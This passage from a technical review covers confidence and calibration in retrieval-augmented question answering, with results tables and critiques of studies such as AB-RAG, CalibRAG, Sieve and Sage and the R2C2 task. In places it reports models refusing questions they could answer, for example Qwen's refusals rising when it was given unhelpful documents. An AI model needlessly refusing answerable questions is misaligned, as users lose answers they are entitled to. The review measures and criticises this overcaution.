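Liu and colleagues argue that when one of the passages is false, a model should return to its closed-book answer and confidence, because it can't determine which passage is right. Soudani and colleagues would instead have the model's uncertainty follow the retrieved text. Each rule suits a certain kind of collection, since a model should usually defer to a company's current price list but place less trust in a page from the open web. A general rule for confidence therefore has to account for how reliable the documents are, which neither the model's confidence nor the retrieval score measures.

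### Confidence on medical questions

Some models may be able to tell a useful document from an irrelevant one. In *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024) gave nine models multiple-choice medical questions with no documents, with an explanation of the right answer, or with three documents from unrelated questions. They measured confidence as the probability of the model's chosen option. They report that Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 could judge whether a document was relevant, while the Llama and Gemma models struggled.

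The table shows results for two of these models on 2,206 questions from the MedMCQA dataset, with the documents placed after the question. The calibration error is similar to ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers.

| Model and documents | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 49.2% | 67% | 55% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, explanation | 89.1% | 85% | 56% | 7.0 |
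| Qwen2.5-14B, unrelated | 40.8% | 63% | 55% | 17.6 |
| Phi-3.5, none | 51.5% | 62% | 51% | 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5, explanation | 88.5% | 98% | 81% | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5, unrelated | 39.4% | 87% | 80% | 43.4 |

Qwen's results fit the conclusion fairly well. Its confidence rose with a helpful document and hardly changed with unrelated ones, even though the unrelated ones lowered its accuracy. Phi's results do not fit, because unrelated documents raised its confidence in wrong answers from 51% to 80%. It averaged about 83% confidence while getting only 39% of the questions right.

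Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was worse still, falling from 59.0% to 20.9% even when the prompt included the explanation. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the failure may have come from the prompt format rather than an inability to use the document.

The study's second dataset, PubMedQA, adds little. Its confidence figures for answers given with documents are identical to those for MedMCQA, apparently by mistake. Some are also impossible, because entropy over three answer options can't exceed ln 3 (about 1.10), and the study reports values up to 1.38.

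Documents from unrelated questions are also an easy test of relevance. A hospital's search is more likely to return a page about the right drug but the wrong dose or patient group, and this experiment doesn't show whether Qwen would detect that mismatch.

### Testing confidence again after adding retrieval

The same model can be well calibrated when the search succeeds and poorly calibrated when it fails. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used agreement among 16 sampled answers as the confidence signal and evaluated it with the Brier score, for which lower is better. On a set of English questions, Llama scored 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten unhelpful documents, and 0.026 when one of the ten contained the answer. These scores exclude refusals.

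Retrieved documents also changed how often Qwen2.5-7B refused to answer. It refused 2.7% of questions without documents and 36.3% with ten unhelpful documents, including 35.5% of the questions it could answer from memory. When one document contained the answer, it refused none. Unhelpful text can therefore make a model refuse questions that it answered correctly in a closed-book test.

A builder who adds retrieval should measure the model's confidence again with documents in the prompt, using questions with known answers. The test should report results separately for successful searches, failed searches and searches that return a false passage, because good results on the first group can hide poor results on the others. For instance, an 80% confidence cutoff that works when Phi-3.5 has the right medical explanation would accept many wrong answers when its documents are unrelated.

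The closed-book measurement is still useful. Zhou and colleagues compared a model's uncertainty with and without documents to decide whether it should answer from memory, use the documents or abstain. They tested this method with ten unhelpful documents, using cutoffs chosen on separate questions. The model needlessly refused 28.2% of the questions it could answer, down from 77.0% with a single cutoff on its uncertainty. The share of all questions that it either answered correctly or rightly refused rose from 43.7% to 52.3%.

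## Do retrieval and internal signals work better together?

One way to combine retrieval and internal signals is to compare a model's uncertainty with and without the retrieved documents. Other designs add retrieval scores, judgements of each passage or a separate filter. The benefit depends on how good each signal is and on whether the signals fail on the same questions.

Suppose a system gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A check on the search results passes 70 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones, and a check on the model's confidence passes the same number of each. Each check alone has an AUROC of 0.70, and 70% of the answers it passes are right.

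| Checks passed | If the errors are independent | If the errors are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 49 right, 9 wrong | 70 right, 30 wrong |
| One | 42 right, 42 wrong | None |
| Neither | 9 right, 49 wrong | 30 right, 70 wrong |

If the two checks err independently, 84% of the answers that pass both are right, and ranking answers by the number of checks passed gives an AUROC of 0.78. If both checks err on the same answers, the second adds no information.

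Real signals fall somewhere between these cases. The IEEE's 2011 booklet can raise both the retrieval score and the model's confidence in "Schwefel", because the booklet is in the model's prompt. The model's closed-book confidence can't change with the booklet, so it is more likely to fail on different questions from the retrieval score. Earlier combinations brought moderate gains. Tian and colleagues improved correlation by about 0.1 when they added answer perplexity to retrieval predictors, and the sufficiency rule of Joren and colleagues improved accuracy by 2% to 10%.

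### A weighted sum

The simplest design adds the signals up. Kamthan (2026), in *AB-RAG*, uses

confidence = 0.7 S₁ + 0.05 S₂ + 0.25 S₃

*S₁* is the model's certainty, measured as the average probability of the answer's tokens or, if token probabilities are unavailable, the share of three sampled answers that agree. *S₂* is the cosine similarity between the answer and the retrieved text, rescaled from 0 to 1. *S₃* is the variance of the reranker's scores, also rescaled. As in NQC, a wide spread counts as a sign of a good search. If the confidence is below 0.6, the system adds five passages and answers again, for up to three rounds.

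The table gives AUROCs for 200 questions per row.

| Model and questions | Combined | Certainty (S₁) | Similarity (S₂) | Spread (S₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, HotpotQA | 0.600 | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.429 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HotpotQA | 0.644 | 0.651 | 0.568 | 0.550 |
| Claude Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.682 | 0.769 | 0.353 | 0.572 |
| Claude Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.733 | 0.776 | 0.374 | 0.594 |

The combined score did worse than the model's certainty alone in all four tests, which Kamthan does not point out. Claude's answers were more often wrong when they were more similar to the retrieved text. Kamthan attributes this to comparing an answer of a few words with a long passage. The grading may also contribute, since it marks "Wichita, Kansas" wrong when the reference answer is "Wichita", and the longer answer may resemble the passage more.

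Kamthan first subtracted the spread of scores, then reversed the sign after finding an AUROC of 0.427 with Claude on HotpotQA. Reversing a signal turns an AUROC of *x* into 1 − *x*, so the new figure of 0.573 reflects the same weak relationship. The reversed sign is wrong for Qwen.

The published formula can't have produced all of these results. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, so the confidence can't exceed 0.7 + 0.05 + 0.0625, or about 0.81. With a cutoff of 0.9, every question should have gone through all three rounds, but on HotpotQA Claude averaged 2.6 rounds and Qwen averaged 1.3. Some results must come from another version of the formula, and the published one may rank answers better or worse than the table suggests.

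With the published weights, the retrieval signals also have almost no effect on when to stop. Confidence is at most 0.58 if two of the three sampled answers agree and at least 0.7 if all three do, so the 0.6 cutoff for Llama and Claude is met only when all three agree.

In Kamthan's main result, 57.6% of Claude's high-confidence answers on TriviaQA were right, compared with none of its 61 low-confidence ones. This separation is useful, but agreement alone might have produced it. Searching again when confidence was low raised accuracy from 35.5% to 40.0% for Claude on TriviaQA and from 39.5% to 45.0% for Llama on HotpotQA. With 200 questions, both gains could be noise.

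### Learning which passages help a particular model

A fixed sum gives a passage the same credit whichever model uses it. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, instead train a small model to predict how useful each passage is to a particular answering model. They give the answering model one passage at a time and label the passage

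utility = (a + e) / 2

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *e* is an entailment model's estimate of how well the passage supports the answer. A right answer with support of 0.8 gives a utility of 0.9, and a wrong answer with the same support gives 0.4.

Asked who sings "Does He Love You" with Reba McEntire, Gemma2-9B correctly answered "Linda Davis" when given a passage about the song, but "Trisha Yearwood" when given one about an album of duets. For a new question, a small model predicts the utility of each of five passages, and the highest prediction serves as the confidence in the final answer.

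The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. For P(True), the prompt included the passages and 20 worked examples.

| Questions | Answer perplexity | P(True) | Passage utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| WebQuestions | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| PopQA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| RefuNQ (things that don't exist) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

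Across three answering models and these six datasets, passage utility beat P(True) in 14 of 18 comparisons and tied in one. Its lead was largest on RefuNQ, where a model may make up an answer and then rate it as true. It did much worse than P(True) on TriviaQA with Llama, perhaps because Llama can answer many of those questions from its training and depends less on the passages.

This success depended on information about the answering model. When Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata ranked the training passages by entailment alone, the average AUROC fell by about 0.08 for each model. With the full version, Gemma2-2B was more accurate than the larger Gemma2-27B when it could abstain. It got 68% right on the four-fifths of questions with the highest utility scores, while Gemma2-27B got 65% right when it answered every question.

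Passage utility had some advantage in the comparison, because its predictor was trained on questions from each dataset. The researchers also suggest adding the answer's probability as an input but do not test it, so we can't tell from their results whether the two signals work better together. Taking the highest utility can also overrate a wrong answer. If one passage names the right singer and another names the wrong one, the first still gives the answer a high score, even if the model takes its answer from the second.

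### Choosing documents by the expected decision

Jang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, also train a predictor on outcomes, and they use it to choose the document. Their system, CalibRAG, aims to predict whether a user who relies on the model's advice will reach the right decision. Llama-3.1-8B plays both parts in training:

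1. The search returns 20 documents for a question, and Llama writes advice based on each one.
2. A second copy of Llama, acting as the user, makes ten decisions based on that advice. If seven are right, the document's label is 0.7.
3. A version of Llama with a few extra trainable weights learns to predict this label from the query and the document, before any advice exists. It also takes into account how much randomness the simulated user's decisions have.

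For a new question, CalibRAG selects the document with the highest predicted chance of a right decision and reports that chance as its confidence. If that chance is below 0.5, the system can rewrite the query and search again. The predictor uses Llama's internal features, so it can in principle learn which documents Llama needs.

On HotpotQA, Jang and colleagues compared CalibRAG with two rerankers, using the rerankers' scores as confidence.

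| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reranker | 35.0% | 0.607 | 0.477 |
| GPT-3.5 as reranker | 38.5% | 0.606 | 0.248 |
| CalibRAG | 42.4% | 0.725 | 0.106 |

The calibration comparison is unfair to the rerankers, because their scores were not designed as probabilities and a builder could have recalibrated them on labelled questions. Recalibrating with a single rising curve would not change the AUROC, so the 0.12 gap in AUROC is better evidence. But each method chose its own documents and produced different answers, so the AUROCs measure ranking on different sets of answers.

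CalibRAG also beat four ways of fine-tuning a model to express confidence, including on medical questions with a search engine not used in its training. Those methods received only the top search result, while CalibRAG chose from 20. Its calibration was still better when the researchers stopped it from choosing documents. The tests involved no human users and did not include the model's closed-book confidence as a separate baseline.

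### Filtering before answering

Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, use two models to decide whether to answer. The Sieve, a classifier with about 1/54 as many parameters as the answering model, estimates the probability that the retrieved documents include misleading text alongside the right answer. If that probability is at least 50%, the system abstains. Otherwise, the Sage, a language model fine-tuned to abstain when evidence is missing, receives the documents and either answers or abstains.

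The table compares results on 491 medical questions with those of DTA-chatQA, an existing model trained to abstain. The first and last rows are calculated from the study's answer rates and accuracies.

| Outcome | DTA-chatQA | Sieve and Sage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 54 | 46 |
| Wrong answer | 319 | 140 |
| Abstained when it should | 108 | 289 |
| Abstained needlessly | 10 | 16 |

The two-stage system avoided more than half of the wrong answers but also lost eight right ones. It was faster, taking 323 milliseconds per question compared with 502, because the Sage doesn't process the documents that the Sieve rejects. But three-quarters of the answers it gave were still wrong. The test also heavily favors abstaining, which was the right response to 375 of the 491 questions. A system that never answered would have been right 76% of the time, compared with 68% for Sieve and Sage.

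A separate filter helps by showing why the system abstained. When the Sieve flagged a set of five documents, Won and colleagues could remove one document at a time and recheck the rest. On 113 flagged questions from one dataset, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%.

The researchers made the misleading documents by changing a name in the right answer, negating the statement or applying it to another subject, then expanding the result to full length. They trained the Sieve only on changed names, and it still detected the other two kinds. They suggest that it learned to notice inconsistencies between documents. If so, it may miss a false document that no other document contradicts. Their three categories leave out this case, because documents count as "distracted" only if the right answer is also present. The right answer was absent when a passage in Setiawan's tests named Anne Archer as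 the singer, and it would be absent if the search found the 2011 booklet but missed the 2010 one.

### Telling the model its score or asking it a question

A builder without training data might include the retrieval score in the prompt. Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, tested this with GPT-4.1 and Mistral-Small-3.1. Their system, CERTA, adds "Your overall certainty is" to the prompt, followed by the cosine similarity between the question and the retrieved text, and explains how to interpret the number. Another version calls the model a second time with an average of that similarity and the answer's similarities to the text and to the question.

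| Prompt | "I don't know" answers (of 180) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG prompt | 106 |
| Asks the model to be honest about its certainty | 124 |
| Adds the question–text similarity | 149 |
| Adds all three similarities | 142 |

The study gives the total as 240 runs per prompt, but 90 combinations of question and text with two models make 180.

Models clearly abstained more often, but the study doesn't show that their answers became more accurate. Only four of its 30 questions had a definite factual answer. The others asked about preferences, morals and leading claims, or had no known answer, such as "What is the meaning of life?". Even when the text fully addressed the question, GPT-4.1 gave a definite answer to 22 of the 30 questions with the ordinary prompt, but only 12 when the prompt included the similarity score. Giving fewer definite answers may be appropriate for questions of taste,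 but it would be a serious drawback when people are looking for facts.

Users' trust may not have improved either. Di Scala and colleagues built a dashboard to display the scores but did not test it with users. They note that the similarities tended to be around 0.5, since only identical texts reach 1. A model that treats 0.5 as a 50% chance of being right will hedge even when its text is excellent. Replacing the similarities with random numbers would have shown whether the models responded to the information or only to a low number.

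Asking the model about each document addresses a more relevant question. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ask whether a document contains enough information to answer, then compute

q = Pr(yes) / (Pr(yes) + Pr(no))

from the probabilities of the model's next word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, *q* is 0.75. As the model writes, the method adds to *q* a measure of how confidently each document predicts the next word. It then adjusts the model's word scores towards those from the document with the highest total and away from those from the document with the lowest:

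new scores = scores with all documents + ε × (scores with best − scores with worst)

where ε is the difference between the two totals.

The main test used 568 invented facts about companies, which no model could know from training. Each question came with one correct document, mixed with false, outdated and irrelevant ones. With five documents, accuracy rose from 11.4% to 16.7% for Qwen3.5-2B, from 17.8% to 21.5% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 15.0% to 20.3% for Phi-3-medium. On four ordinary question sets, the gains were at most 1.7 points.

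Nearly all of the benefit came from the yes-or-no question. Compared with the combined method, using that question alone changed Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on the company questions by only about 0.2 points. Using word-level confidence alone lowered accuracy by 6.3 points with five documents, to below that of ordinary prompting. The combined method is still wrong on about four in five company questions. Like other sufficiency checks, the yes-or-no question can't detect a false document.

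No one has directly compared the two approaches. Li and colleagues argue that similarity scores measure relevance rather than sufficiency, but they did not test a version that chose documents by similarity. They measured accuracy, so their evidence for asking the model is stronger than the evidence for including similarity scores in the prompt, which mainly shows that models became more cautious.

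### Testing a combined score

Builders should report a combined score's results separately for correct, missing and false evidence, as they should for any confidence signal used with documents. They should also split the questions by whether the model usually knows the answer, which they can check by asking each question several times without documents.

| Retrieved text | Model usually knows the answer | Model doesn't know it |
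|---|---|---|
| Contains the right answer | Answer | Answer |
| Lacks the answer | Answer from memory, if the rules allow it | Abstain |
| Contains a false answer | Keep the remembered answer or abstain | Abstain |

Researchers should compare the combined score with each signal alone in every cell. Closed-book confidence should help most in the left column, and checking the passages should help most when the answer is missing. Both may fail in the bottom right cell, because neither the model nor the documents provide evidence against the false answer.

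The comparison must also use the same answers for every score. If one method changes the documents, the builder should measure its effect on accuracy separately. The builder should fit weights and cutoffs on one set of questions and test them on another, using the same labelled examples to fit each single signal as to fit the combination. *AB-RAG* shows why the results table should include the single signals, and the medical test in *Sieve and Sage* shows why it should include a system that always abstains.

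### The R2C2 task

R2C2, short for "RAG Responses: Confident and Correct?", is a public test of confidence in retrieval systems. It is part of NTCIR, a Japanese series of shared evaluations of search and language technology, and concludes at a conference in Tokyo on 8–10 December 2026.

*Evaluating the Modesty of RAG Systems at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues) describes a task in which teams answer questions about films using about 550,000 documents from Wikipedia and a Star Wars encyclopedia. One example asks for an actor who starred in a film called *The Manchurian Candidate* and later played Captain America (Anthony Mackie). Some teams submit ranked passages, which all teams can use. Others submit an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100 and up to ten supporting statements from the passages.

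The organisers measure confidence with the harmonic mean of rewards (HMR). With confidence on a scale from 0 to 1,

R_U = average confidence in right answers

R_O = 1 − average confidence in wrong answers

HMR = 2 R_U R_O / (R_U + R_O)

A system whose confidence averages 0.9 on right answers and 0.6 on wrong ones has rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 and an HMR of 0.55. Unlike ECE, the two separate rewards show whether a system is overconfident when wrong or underconfident when right.

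But HMR does not measure calibration. If a system is right 92% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 92%, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its HMR is 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.15. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would raise this to 0.5, the highest score possible without distinguishing between answers. HMR mainly rewards a large gap between the confidence in right answers and the confidence in wrong ones.

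In *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, Knafou, Mottin and colleagues (2026) computed confidence from records of how their system searched and gathered evidence, without asking the model to rate itself. The system ranked 6th of 25 on accuracy, at 92.2%, but 13th on HMR, at 0.49. Assigning 50% confidence to every answer would have scored slightly higher, at 0.5.

The team then wrote new rules for the same recorded signals, which would have raised accuracy to 93.8% and HMR to 0.70. If they wrote the rules after seeing the official results, the gain might be smaller on a new set of questions. The accuracy figures are consistent with 59 right answers out of 64 in the official results and 60 with the new rules. If so, half of the official HMR depended on only five wrong answers. Knafou and colleagues also propose multiplying HMR by accuracy, because a system can raise its HMR by giving wrong answers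 with low confidence.

R2C2 does not test the hardest part, which is deciding when to distrust the retrieved text. Sakai, Fang and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Report on the 1st Workshop on Beyond Relevance-Based EValuation of RAG Systems* that the organisers plant no false passages and expect teams to trust what is retrieved. The automatic grader also treats a team's supporting statements as true once it has checked them against the passages. Workshop participants suggested adding false passages to find out when a system follows its documents over its own knowledge.
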